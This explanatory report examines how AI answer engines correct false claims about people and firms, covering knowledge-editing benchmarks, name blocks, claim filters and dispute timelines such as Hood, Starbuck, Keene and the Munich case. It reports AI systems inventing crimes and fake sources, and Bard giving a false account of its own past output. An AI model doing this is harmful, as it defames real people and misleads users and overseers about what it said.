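Other researchers have studied lifelong editing, in which one model receives a long series of edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) presents a method called GLIME, which repeats some earlier edits each time it adds a new one. It also keeps new changes out of the directions that earlier edits used, much as AlphaEdit protects a key in the worked example. To preserve general writing quality, it trains the model on pairs of good and bad answers to unrelated questions.

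*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes StableEdit, a method that keeps a running record of the typical size and direction of past changes and uses it to rescale each new one. Early edits help later ones because they make the record more accurate. The table compares the three methods on ZsRE.

| Method | Model | Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
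| EtCon | Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 73.5% | 63.1% | 30.2% |
| GLIME | Llama-3.1-8B | 743 | 67.0% | 59.8% | 13.3% |
| StableEdit | Llama-3-8B | 20,000 | 90.6% | 88.4% | 48.2% |

StableEdit's much higher scores probably come from an easier test. Before any editing, Llama-3-8B scored 36.8% on the edited questions in the StableEdit study and 2.8% in the EtCon study, where it had to write its own full answers. Jung and colleagues measured GLIME's reliability at 91.5% with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words as it answers, and 67.0% without it.

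Even so, StableEdit shows that long series of edits don't have to destroy a model. After 500,000 edits from another dataset, StableEdit's reliability on Llama-3-8B was still 72.4%, while MEMIT's was close to zero after about 20,000.

Portability has improved less. EtCon scored 26.2% on Llama-3-8B and 24.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. GLIME scored 63.3% on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts, but only 18.4% on questions that required several steps of reasoning. AlphaEdit scored 7.9% on those. So even with the newest methods, a model may correctly say that the court dismissed the case and still advise a supplier that company X is in a legal dispute.

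### The dispute over side effects

StableEdit's locality score was 48.2% after 20,000 edits, higher than the unedited model's 38.9%. Locality should measure how well a method leaves unrelated answers alone, so an edited model shouldn't be able to score higher than the original.

Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. Many locality tests compare the edited model's answers with a reference answer rather than with the original model's answers. Before editing, Llama-3-8B's answers agreed with the reference on only about 33% of a sample of 2,000 ZsRE questions. The edits may teach the model to answer in the short style used in the test, which would raise its score even though its behaviour has changed.

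Another common test checks only whether the model rates the old answer as more likely than one particular new answer. Suppose an edit changes one man's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the test covers a colleague who still works at the Illinois institute. The model can pass even if its top answer for the colleague is now a university in Texas, as long as it rates the Illinois institute above the Massachusetts one.

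Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's most likely next tokens before and after the edit. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT. By the older test on Multi-Counterfact, locality fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the most likely first token changed for 23% of the questions that the edits should have left alone. On ZsRE, it changed for 54%.

They also varied the strength of MEMIT's penalty for side effects by a factor of 10,000. The older score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the overlap in the ten most likely tokens ranged from 71% to 94%. The older test therefore can't be used to distinguish edits with few side effects from edits with many.

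The new measure is also limited, because it covers only the first token. A model that starts with "It" instead of "The" may still give the same fact, so the 23% isn't an error rate. But it does suggest that a provider shouldn't rely on the older locality scores to decide whether an edit is safe for other people with similar names.

Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why small edits can have wide effects. They break a layer's hidden states down into separate directions and compare the change in each direction with the signal that is normally there:

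relative change = √n × |c| / σ

Here n is the number of text samples, c is the change the edit causes in that direction, and σ measures the strength of the normal signal across the samples. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, σ was about 4,900 in the strongest direction and 0.00004 in the weakest. Relative to the normal signal, a change of the same size is therefore more than 100 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest.

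In experiments by Ren and colleagues, methods that edited the weights consistently damaged the models' basic abilities. A simple system that looked up corrections outside the model did better in every condition they tested. The formula doesn't prove that the weak directions hold anything important, and the researchers don't assume this.

### Seconds to edit, days to release

The edit itself is quick. Li and colleagues timed six methods on Qwen2.5-7B, and the average time per edit ranged from 0.6 seconds for FT-M to 7.8 seconds for MEMIT. Ma and colleagues measured 0.1 seconds for StableEdit on Llama-3-8B. EtCon's consolidation stage is slower and takes about an hour for 15 training steps. Its listed settings use 100 steps, which would take nearly seven hours at the same pace. These are small models, and a leading provider's model would probably need more time and many more processors.

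These timings don't cover testing or release. The provider would have to check that the model no longer mentions the lawsuit in differently worded questions, other languages and longer conversations. It would also need to ask the model about the Ohio firm and other companies with similar names, and repeat its general tests of ability and safety. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds some of this checking into the editing process. Its system stores edits in separate copies of part of a layer, finds the copy that produces the most errors, and deletes and retrains it. But a provider would still have to test the complete model before releasing it.

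Suppose an edit takes 10 seconds, consolidation 7 hours, testing 2 days and a gradual release to the provider's servers 3 days, for a total of about 5.3 days. Making the edit a hundred times faster would save less than 10 seconds. If the provider also collected complaints into weekly batches, the average would rise to about 8.8 days. The edit and consolidation times are based on rough timings and the other figures are invented, but testing and release would probably take most of the time in practice too.

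The published experiments don't show whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic edits its deployed models this way. The tests described here used openly available models, nearly all with 6 to 8 billion weights. In the 2024 complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. Replacing one date with another should be one of the easier cases for knowledge editing, so OpenAI apparently didn't have an edit it was willing to use at the time.

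An edit also applies to only one set of weights. If an answer engine uses a large model for difficult questions and a small one for easy questions, the provider has to edit and test both. When the provider trains a replacement from scratch, the edit doesn't carry over, and the new model may learn the false claim again. The provider would therefore have to keep a list of past corrections and test every new model against it before release.

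## Can the provider simply block the claim?

A provider can often block a false claim within hours, because it can change just the software around the model, without waiting for a crawler or testing an edited model. But the quickest blocks also remove a lot of accurate information.

To block a claim precisely, the software has to recognise the entity (the company X in Leeds, not the one in Ohio), recognise the claim (that a supplier has sued it), and then suppress the answer or replace the false part. Broader measures skip some of the recognition, so they are quick to set up.

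| Measure | What the software must recognise | What readers lose besides the claim | Likely time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the product | Nothing | Every answer | Hours |
| Switch off summaries for a query | The wording of the question | The rest of the summary | Hours |
| Refuse a name | The name | Everything about everyone with that name | Hours |
| Filter a claim | The entity and the claim | Answers stopped by mistake | Hours for a simple rule, days for a tested filter |
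| Supply a correction | The entity and preferably the topic | Little, if the correction is right | Hours to days |

These times are estimates, and they start when someone at the provider decides to act on the complaint.

### Withdrawing the product

Gemma is a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. In 2025 people could also use it in AI Studio, Google's website for developers. When someone asked it "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma invented an accusation against Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, and supplied links to support it. In a letter to Google quoted by Android Authority, Blackburn wrote that the links led to error pages and unrelated articles.

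Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, saying that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions there, which Google had never intended. The removal stopped the claim from appearing on that site without anyone having to work out why the model had generated it.

Google's action didn't stop the claim elsewhere, because a provider can't withdraw weights that are on other people's computers. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire*, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office on 21 November 2025, summarises Google's reply. Google acknowledged that developers could still use Gemma, and Blackburn objected that they had already built it into hundreds of applications.

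Blackburn also noted that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and argued that Google therefore knew how to prevent it. The comparison suggests that the claim was avoidable. But Gemini may have searched the web or had more information about Blackburn, so its answer isn't evidence that Google had a filter for the claim.

Few complainants could expect the provider to withdraw its product. Offering Gemma in AI Studio was a minor part of Google's business, whereas AI Overviews is part of its main search engine. Google is unlikely to switch it off over a false claim that a roofing firm was sued.

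### Switching off summaries for one query

Google can also stop showing an overview for a particular search. The best-documented example concerns health rather than defamation. In January 2026, The Guardian reported misleading overviews about liver tests, and Google removed them for two queries, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Two days after The Guardian reported the removal, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither query produced an overview.

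Blocking an AI overview for one search can leave the same false claim available under other wordings. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust found that searching for "lft reference range" still brought up the same incorrect information, according to Android Authority. If Google switched off the overview for "Has company X been sued?", a customer could still get the false claim by asking "Is company X in legal trouble?"

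The removal also didn't correct the information. People who entered the two liver queries saw excerpts from ordinary search results instead. For company X, such an excerpt might come from the blogger's false post. Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information accurate, and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that Google doesn't comment on individual removals. Someone who noticed that an overview was gone couldn't tell whether Google considered it false.

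A rule for a whole topic would be harder to get around by rewording. Google said in a 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, that it aims not to show overviews for hard news. It could do the same for questions about whether a private person has a criminal record. That would protect people who don't yet know about a false claim, but it would also remove accurate answers about convictions.

### Brian Hood and the refused names

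Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, exposed bribery at a subsidiary of the country's central bank in the 2000s. ChatGPT generated the false claim that he had been found guilty in the case and had spent 30 months in jail. Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI on 21 March 2023 and gave it 28 days to fix the errors, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

Hood later told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that even finding out where to send the letter had been difficult. OpenAI ignored it at first. After several follow-ups, it sent what Hood called an aggressive reply, which relied on a small disclaimer about ChatGPT's accuracy. OpenAI nevertheless changed the product. The newer version of ChatGPT began describing Hood's role correctly, and the older one gave an error message when someone asked about his past.

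It isn't clear whether OpenAI met the deadline. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* says a reader pointed out that ChatGPT broke on Hood's name about a month after the threat to sue. In a comment under the article, Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards dated the filter to April 2023, which would be 11 to 40 days after the letter.

Accounts of how the dispute ended also differ. Edwards wrote of a settlement, and Willison (2024) repeated this, but Hood's own account doesn't mention one. Hood told The Courier that a court case would have been too expensive, and that OpenAI's changes had reduced the damages a court might award. Wilding (2024), a media law specialist in Sydney, gives a similar explanation and adds that it would have been hard to prove that many people had seen the false answers. Hood's account seems the most reliable, and it indicates that the demand ended with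 a change to the product but no lawsuit.

The block became widely known at the end of November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT wouldn't say "David Mayer". Others soon found that it also refused the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that including one of the tested names anywhere in a message, even halfway through a conversation, produced an error and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards had the same result, which suggests the software was checking what the model wrote as well as what the user typed.

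Some of the six had an obvious reason to be on a list. Turley, a law professor, had written in 2023 that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation and a Washington Post article to support it. He told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had described using European privacy law to request the deletion of personal data. But Zittrain, another law professor, had made no such complaint, and nobody seemed to know why Faber's name was there.

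OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, Deccan Herald reported. ChatGPT could output the name again by the Monday after users noticed the problem, so OpenAI could evidently change the list within days. A spokesperson wouldn't discuss individual cases but said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

The episode shows how crude a name block is. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that ChatGPT wouldn't acknowledge a user who had entered "David Mayer" as their own name. Some people speculated that the rule concerned a theatre historian of that name, who had been confused with a Chechen militant on terrorist watch lists. Others decided that ChatGPT was protecting a member of the Rothschild family, and 404 Media counted five threads about it on a conspiracy forum. A person who wants a false story to fade may not welcome that attention.

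Hood, the mayor, arguably lost more than the others. A court had praised his courage in reporting the bribery, and in early 2024 the newer ChatGPT apparently got the story right. By December, a reader who asked ChatGPT about him got an error message instead of the account that cleared his name.

### Filtering the claim instead of the name

A claim filter would let ChatGPT talk about Hood without saying that he went to prison. The provider could write down the false claim and have a second, smaller model check for it in each draft answer that mentions the right Hood. If the smaller model flagged a draft, the software would block it or have ChatGPT write another.

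A keyword filter wouldn't be enough, because it would block corrections along with the false claim. "A supplier sued company X" and "There is no record that a supplier sued company X" share most of their words. The provider would also have to check the whole sentence before blocking it. Since chatbots usually display answers as they write them, the provider would have to delay the text slightly or delete a sentence the reader had already started to read.

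Paraphrases are probably the hardest part of blocking a claim. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes allegations by James Keene, an author who is suing Google in Illinois. Keene alleges that Google's answers said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and later that it was for murdering three women. When asked about Keene's net worth, Google allegedly answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". In June 2026, long after Keene says he told Google about the error, an AI Overview allegedly said he was in prison in Butner, North Carolina.

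Keene hasn't proved these allegations, and they don't indicate that Google had tried a filter, but they are a useful test for one. A filter for the word "murder" would miss the Butner sentence, and a filter for "life sentence" would miss the answer about net worth. To catch all the alleged answers, the provider would have to define the claim as something like "Keene is a convicted criminal now in prison", and the filter would have to recognise answers that only imply it.

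A Munich court has in effect ordered Google to block particular claims. PPC Land reports that an injunction of 28 May 2026 prohibits AI Overviews from repeating a list of allegations about two publishers, including that they run fraud schemes and lure customers into subscription traps. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. Google can still describe the companies in other ways. It had argued that the requests were too vague. The court disagreed, but anyone building the filter would still have to decide, for example, whether "some customers complain of unexpected invoices" repeats a banned claim.

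Providers don't say whether they have filters of this kind. In its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, OpenAI promises to consider requests to correct or remove false output in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Those capabilities seem to have been limited in 2024. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the complaint about a wrong date of birth was his. OpenAI had told him that it couldn't stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date. If Edwards is right about when the name filter began, OpenAI could already block a whole name by then, but not an individual fact.

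### How much does each block remove?

Suppose an answer engine gives 1,000 answers a day that contain the name John Smith. Of these, 900 are about other John Smiths and 100 are about the teacher who has complained. Ten of those 100 falsely say that he was convicted of fraud.

A name block stops all 10 false answers. It also suppresses the other 990, of which 90 are about the teacher.

Now suppose the provider uses a claim filter that catches 90% of the false answers and wrongly stops 1% of the rest:

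false answers stopped = 0.90 × 10 = 9

other answers suppressed = 0.01 × 990 ≈ 10

The filter suppresses about one hundredth as many legitimate answers as the name block, but roughly half of what it stops is still legitimate, because legitimate answers far outnumber false ones. If only one answer in 1,000 contained the claim, the filter would stop 0.9 false answers a day and suppress about 10 legitimate ones. Those 10 may be especially valuable, because a filter is most likely to mistake accurate reports about the John Smith who really was convicted for the false claim.

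It would help if software first picked out the answers about the right John Smith. Suppose it finds 95 of the 100 answers about the teacher but wrongly includes 18 of the 900 about other people. If the filter then checks only those 113 answers and is as accurate as before, it stops about 8.6 false answers and suppresses only about one other answer.

One or two false answers a day still get through, so roughly 30 to 45 people a month read that the teacher is a fraudster. A 90% filter reduces the harm but never ends the correction latency. The name block ends it, at least for answers that spell the name in the usual way.

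All these figures are invented. No one seems to have published measurements of how accurately a claim filter works on answers about real people.

### Giving the model a stored correction

The provider can give the model the right information before it answers, rather than checking the answer afterwards. For each upheld complaint, it would keep a record describing the person or company, the false claim, the accurate statement and the evidence. When a question or a retrieved page mentioned the Leeds company X, the software would add a note to the model's input, such as "No court record shows a supplier suing company X, the roof tile maker in Leeds."

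This relies on leading models' tendency to follow what they have just read, which they did about 98% to 99% of the time in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Those tests didn't cover accusations against real people, where the model might also have to weigh the note against several pages that repeat the false claim.

A mistake by the software also does less harm with this method. The model can usually still answer the question if the software supplies an irrelevant correction, whereas a claim filter that wrongly stops an answer leaves the reader with nothing.

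This method also has problems. A customer who asks "Which Leeds roofing firms have been sued?" hasn't named company X, so the software may not find the note until the model has started to write the name. If the model mentions the denial when someone asks about opening hours, it spreads a rumour the customer had never heard. The note can also become false, because a supplier might really sue company X next year, so someone would have to review it regularly.

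A provider could combine the two methods. Suppose the software finds the note for 95% of the questions that would have produced the false claim about the teacher, and the model follows it 98% of the time. About 0.7 of the 10 false answers a day would remain. A filter that catches 90% of those would leave 0.07 a day, or about one false answer every two weeks. The real result would probably be worse, because an unusually worded question could cause both methods to fail.

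### Languages, voice and developers

A rule written for English may not work in other languages. In Russian, John Smith becomes "Джон Смит", and the ending of the name changes with the grammar of the sentence. A list of exact spellings would need many entries for one person. A model that compares meanings should handle these variations better.

Voice answers are harder to block because names such as Mayer and Meyer can sound the same. If the software writes the answer as text before speaking it, it can check the text first. If the model produces speech directly, the provider has to transcribe and check it quickly enough to stop the sentence, and the listener will still have heard the first part.

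Developer access is a better-documented gap. Willison noted that the 2024 name block affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps and that OpenAI's developer interface still produced the names. OpenAI's Europe privacy policy also excludes content that the company processes for business customers, such as those using the developer interface. A bank that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model could therefore keep showing its credit officers the false lawsuit claim after ChatGPT has stopped, and Company X might not know that the assistant exists.

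A provider could offer its list of blocks and corrections to developers. But the list would contain the names of people who had complained and the accusations against them, so sharing it widely could harm those people further.

### Who gets a block, and who might abuse one?

A convicted fraudster has as much reason as an innocent person to ask for a block. OpenAI asks people who file a removal request for ChatGPT to provide proof of identity, links to the chats and detailed reasons. It then weighs accuracy against factors such as the person's public role, the age of any conviction and the public interest. But it assesses accuracy from the information submitted with the request, and states that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts".

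If the provider relies on documents to decide what to block, a fraudster with a convincing forgery might get a true report removed, and an innocent person may have no document to send. OpenAI gives a court decision as an example of an authoritative source. That would help correct a false claim about a dismissed lawsuit, but no court decision exists for a lawsuit that was invented.

The process is also for personal information, so company X probably can't use it for a claim about the firm. Google's channels are more general. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a guide by a Taiwanese reputation service, explains that users can report an AI Overview through the "dislike" button beneath it and report a legal problem with a Gemini answer through a menu.

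Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. OpenAI and Google both decline to discuss individual cases, so a journalist who finds that an engine won't mention a politician's conviction can't easily learn whether the politician asked for that. Publishing the full list of blocked claims would repeat the accusations, but a provider could publish the number of blocks, the grounds for them and how long they last. It could also let an independent reviewer see the list.

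A claim filter is less useful than a name block to someone hiding the truth, because it removes one statement and leaves the rest of the person's record. A stored correction is riskier. If a fraudster obtains one to hide a conviction, the engine gives users a false denial instead of just omitting the conviction.

### Blocking as a stopgap

Techdirt argues that blocking names is neither sustainable nor scalable, and that people who publish a chatbot's output without checking it should be liable for the harm. The argument against blocking is persuasive for a permanent name block. But making publishers liable would do little for company X if a credit officer reads the false claim and refuses a loan, because the officer hasn't published anything.

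The case for a temporary block is stronger because the other corrections take so long. At 10 false answers a day, the teacher would face 210 during a three-week wait for the search index and about 2,400 during an eight-month wait for a new model. A filter that catches 90% of them would reduce those totals to 21 and about 240.

The provider could block the name for the first few days, while staff build and test the filter. If that takes two days, the block prevents 20 false answers and suppresses 1,980 others, or 99 for each false one. If nobody else had the name, only 100 answers a day would contain it, and the block would suppress 9 others for each false one. That may be reasonable when the claim is that someone committed murder, but hardly when it is a wrong date of birth.

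In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that OpenAI had updated its model and ChatGPT no longer made the claim, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the training data. If a provider lifts a block without checking whether the model still generates the claim, it could return the same day.

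A block may also stay in place after it is no longer needed. ChatGPT was refusing Hood's name in December 2024, more than 18 months after the first reports of the block and well after a newer model reportedly began describing him correctly. A review date for each block would at least prompt someone to check whether the engine can now give the right answer.

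## How long did correction take in the public disputes?

A provider can often block a false claim within hours of deciding to, but in the public disputes people were still seeing the claims long after the first complaint. The time from notice to the last recorded appearance of the claim ranged from 8 days, in the Munich case, to 384 days, in James Keene's lawsuit against Google. Nobody has documented when any of these claims stopped for good, so correction took at least this long and could have taken much longer.

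The dates also vary in reliability. In the Munich case, a court weighed evidence from both sides. In the four American disputes, most dates come from the plaintiffs, who have a reason to make the provider look slow, and no court has decided whether those dates are accurate. A date marked "alleged" below comes only from the plaintiff.

### Munich: 115 days to an order, but not to a correction

The Munich record is the most reliable of the five. According to the judgment of the city's regional court (LG München I, 2026), the dispute began with a Google search for a publisher's name and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "fraud scheme"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview answered yes and listed the features of the supposed fraud.

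The overview had confused two related publishers with other firms. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Status | Days from notice |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 20 January | First recorded overview | Accepted by the court | −13 |
| 26 January | Second overview, similar | Accepted by the court | −7 |
| 2 February | Lawyers' letter and email to Google, which replies that it can't process complaints at that address and points to a web form | Undisputed | 0 |
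| 10 February | Third overview, similar in substance | Alleged | 8 |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information | Undisputed | 22 |
| Unknown | A different overview replaces the false one | Accepted by the court | 8 to 115 |
| 23 April | Hearing | Court record | 80 |
| 28 May | Injunction | Court record | 115 |

The replacement overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. This was a full correction, a better result than most complainants get. Google probably submitted its evidence of the new text by the hearing. If so, the false version disappeared between 8 and 80 days after notice. PPC Land's timeline of the case omits the replacement, so readers could easily mistake 115 days for the time the claim stayed up.

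The complaint may not have caused the change. Google told the court that the old text was no longer available because of a revision through machine learning. That could mean Google fixed the answer deliberately or that it changed by itself. The court found that Google hadn't compared the overview with its sources even after the publishers complained, which makes a deliberate fix somewhat less likely. The court issued the injunction partly because it thought the old text might come back.

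### Wolf River: when did Google first hear about it?

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company whose legal name is LTL LED, found the false claim on about 2 September 2024, according to its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025). Google was falsely telling people that the state's attorney general had sued the firm over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land reports that a Google search still produced the claim on 11 November 2025, about 435 days later.

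But correction latency starts with notice, and the complaint's account of the facts doesn't mention any message to Google before the lawsuit. PPC Land gives 12 March 2025 as the date on which the company served the complaint on Google, a day after filing it. A letter came with the complaint, 報新聞 reports, claiming $24.7 million in damage for 2024. Someone at Wolf River may have clicked a feedback button earlier, but the first documented notice is the lawsuit itself. The 435 days therefore divide into

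2 September 2024 to 12 March 2025 = 191 days before notice

12 March to 11 November 2025 = 244 days after notice

Google can fairly be held responsible for the 244 days, but not for the earlier 191. The earlier period mattered just as much to the company, which alleges that three customers cancelled contracts worth about $364,000 between 3 and 11 March 2025 after reading about the supposed lawsuit. All three cancelled before Google received the complaint, so even an instant correction would have come too late to keep them.

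Google said it "acted quickly to fix it", which could be true of some searches. The complaint reproduces answers to five queries, all containing the word "lawsuit" or "sued". The search that still produced the claim in November was "wolf river electric complaint". Google may have fixed those five queries and missed this one, as it did with the liver tests. It may also have fixed nothing. No one seems to have published a check of the original five queries from the same day as the November search.

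The answers differed in detail. One dated the attorney general's lawsuit to April 2022 and another to March 2024. A third counted Wolf River, which doesn't lend money, among the solar lenders the state had sued, and mentioned settlements that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Timing each version separately would be a mistake, because a customer would draw the same conclusion from all of them.

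The claim had also begun to spread outside Google. On 27 February 2025 a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company alleges that the user relied on Google's answer. If so, Google's answer had led to a web page that repeated the false claim about a lawsuit, and the engine could retrieve that page later.

### Keene: one claim that came back and several new ones

Keene, the author suing Google in Illinois, filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's summary of it, which includes dates, shows that some of the later answers repeated the original falsehood, while others made different claims. The total length of the dispute doesn't show this difference.

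| Date | What Google's answer allegedly stated | Recurrence or new claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | Keene is serving a life sentence, in a later version for three murders | Original claim |
| 15 June 2026 | He is serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina | Recurrence |
| 8 July 2026 | He was a drug and gun dealer | New |
| 27 September 2026 | He was a drug "kingpin" | New |
| 28 September 2026 | He received ten years for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | New, or a recurrence of the gun claim |

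Keene alleges that he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June. The June 2026 answer came 384 days after the first complaint. The last disputed answer came 489 days after it, but that figure mixes several claims. Keene denies ever selling guns, facing a weapons charge or being a kingpin, and Google couldn't have learned of those denials from a May 2025 complaint about a life sentence.

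In the last row, whether the claim recurred depends on how a claim is defined. If "Keene dealt in guns" and "Keene took part in a weapons conspiracy" count as one claim, it recurred after 82 days. If they count as two, each has appeared only once.

The summary also gives no dated example of the life-sentence claim between the end of June 2025 and 15 June 2026, a gap of almost a year. Google may have suppressed the claim for most of that time before it reappeared, or the claim may have kept appearing and nobody saved a copy.

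Keene alleges that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI platform. If that happened, someone at Google had read the complaint and agreed with it in 2025. The delay appears long even without Keene's account of the notices. Google's lawyers knew about the lawsuit by about 22 September 2025, when it moved from a state court to a federal one, and the alleged recurrence came 266 days later.

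### Starbuck and Meta: a fix that missed the voice feature

Robby Starbuck's complaint against Meta, *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), describes the first week of a correction request almost day by day, but only from his side. On 5 August 2024, an X user posted a screenshot of Meta AI's false claim that Starbuck was at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Starbuck had been at home in Tennessee.

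Starbuck complained within hours. He tagged Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and other senior staff in a post on X, and his lawyer sent the company's chief legal officer a letter that included screenshots and asked for an answer within three days.

An outside lawyer for Meta replied on the third day that an investigation was under way. That day, Meta AI allegedly repeated the claim to at least three people, adding that Starbuck had filmed inside the building. On the fourth day, Meta's support desk answered the same letter as if it were about another user's post, and suggested contacting that user. Meanwhile, Meta's lawyer asked for examples of the false statements. Starbuck's lawyer sent three more screenshots on the fifth day, and by the seventh, Meta AI had allegedly made the claim again.

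Months later, according to Starbuck, Meta removed the name "Robby Starbuck" from the written answers altogether. The complaint's introduction doesn't date this change, which suppressed the answers about Starbuck rather than correcting them. But in April 2025, between 239 and 267 days after notice, Starbuck learned that a voice feature in Instagram and Facebook was saying Starbuck had pleaded guilty over the riot, a stronger form of the original claim. The voice feature also made a new claim, that Starbuck had promoted Holocaust denial.

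Starbuck blames training data that still contained the false claim. Outsiders can't confirm this, but if Meta filtered only the written answers, a new feature using the same or a related model could still repeat the claim aloud.

Starbuck and Meta settled the lawsuit in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on AI issues, according to Insurance Journal's *Conservative Activist Sues Google Over AI-Generated Statements* (2025). The settlement date doesn't show when the voice feature stopped making the claim.

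### Starbuck and Google: three product names, different claims

The dispute with Google began earlier and is harder to time. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), Starbuck alleges that Bard, Google's first public chatbot, invented ties between him and the white nationalist Richard Spencer, along with articles and books that don't exist. Starbuck learned of Bard's claims on 13 December 2023 and posted about them on X the same day, tagging Google and its chief executive.

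A Google employee who had tested Bard and knew two engineers working on it contacted Starbuck that day and asked for details by email. Starbuck posted again on 22 February 2024, this time tagging a senior director on the Bard team, who then followed Starbuck's account. Two days later the employee wrote to apologise for being unable to help, and mentioned having resigned. The complaint had reached people inside Google on the first day, but apparently nobody with both the authority and the willingness to act on it.

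Some of the complaint's evidence is weak. Starbuck cites a reply from Bard which stated that it had been spreading falsehoods since October 2023. The same reply stated that Google had apologised, which Starbuck says is untrue. Because Bard invents sources, its account of its past output is unreliable, and 13 December is a safer date for when the falsehoods were first seen.

By 2025 both the product and the claims had changed. Google had merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024, and Starbuck was now complaining about Gemma, which Google later removed from AI Studio. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge's opinion on whether the case could continue, lists 22 disputed answers from 14 August to 17 October 2025. None of them mentions Spencer, but many make false allegations of sexual misconduct, and four place Starbuck at the Capitol riot, as Meta AI had done a year earlier.

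The dispute between Starbuck and Google lasted 674 days from the first post on X to the last of these answers, but that isn't how long Google took to correct any one claim. In the separate timeline for the Spencer claim, Starbuck alleges that Bard's falsehoods were continuing on 22 February 2024, 71 days after notice, but he gives no dated example from then on. Adams also says that the complaint is vague about what happened between February 2024 and the end of July 2025.

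Correction time for the misconduct claims has to be measured from a different date. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The misconduct claims on the judge's list date from 14 August to 9 October. If the first letter described these claims, they continued for at least 70 days after Google received it. But Adams hadn't seen either letter and didn't know which statements they covered.

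Google publicly said the lawsuit mostly concerned Bard errors "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. If Google fixed the Spencer claim after Starbuck's first post and before the end of that year, the correction took at most 18 days. Starbuck disputes this. Google's statement also doesn't match the lawsuit well, because all 22 answers on the judge's list are from 2025.

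News reports can add to the confusion between products. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) attributes the sexual assault accusations to Bard, while the complaint attributes those of mid-August 2025 to Gemma. This matters for timing because a repair to Bard in 2023 would not have changed the weights of a separate model.

### Where did the time go?

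Companies often mishandled complaints when they first arrived, but this doesn't explain most of the delay. In the Munich case, Google redirected the publishers to a web form, which seems to have added less than a day, because they resubmitted the complaint on 2 February. Meta's support desk misread Starbuck's letter, but by then Meta's lawyer already had it. The clearest mishandling was of the Bard complaint, which spent more than two months with an employee who couldn't get the error fixed. A company without lawyers might lose far more time at this stage than these plaintiffs did, since it may never get past the support desk.

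Assessment took longer than it needed to, at least for the central claims. Google took 22 days to ask the Munich publishers for more information. It argued in court that it couldn't tell whether they were connected to the other firms, and that their letter hadn't explained why the remaining statements were false. But anyone who opened the overview's own sources could have seen that they contained no such connection. The claim about Wolf River was also easy to check, because the attorney general's 2022 announcement named ten parties and Wolf River wasn't one of them. An hour's reading would probably have been enough to justify taking the answer down while staff looked into the rest.

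The other statements could be harder to assess. Google showed the Munich court real customer reviews complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court banned eight of the ten statements the first publisher challenged. It refused to ban one because the publisher hadn't shown that it was false, and the other because it appeared in neither of the recorded overviews. So an assessor might reasonably need weeks to settle every sentence in a long overview. But it is a mistake to leave the whole answer up in the meantime, because the damage comes from the accusation of fraud.

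Complainants can shorten this stage. The Munich publishers gave the court a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other firms. If company X attached a similar statement to its first message, along with the address of each source and the search that produced the answer, the provider would have less reason to write back with questions.

How long the technical fix took is unknown in all five disputes, because no provider has published when its engineers started or finished. Meta removed Starbuck's name months after being notified, but name blocks are quick to set up, so it probably spent most of that time investigating, deciding or trying something else first.

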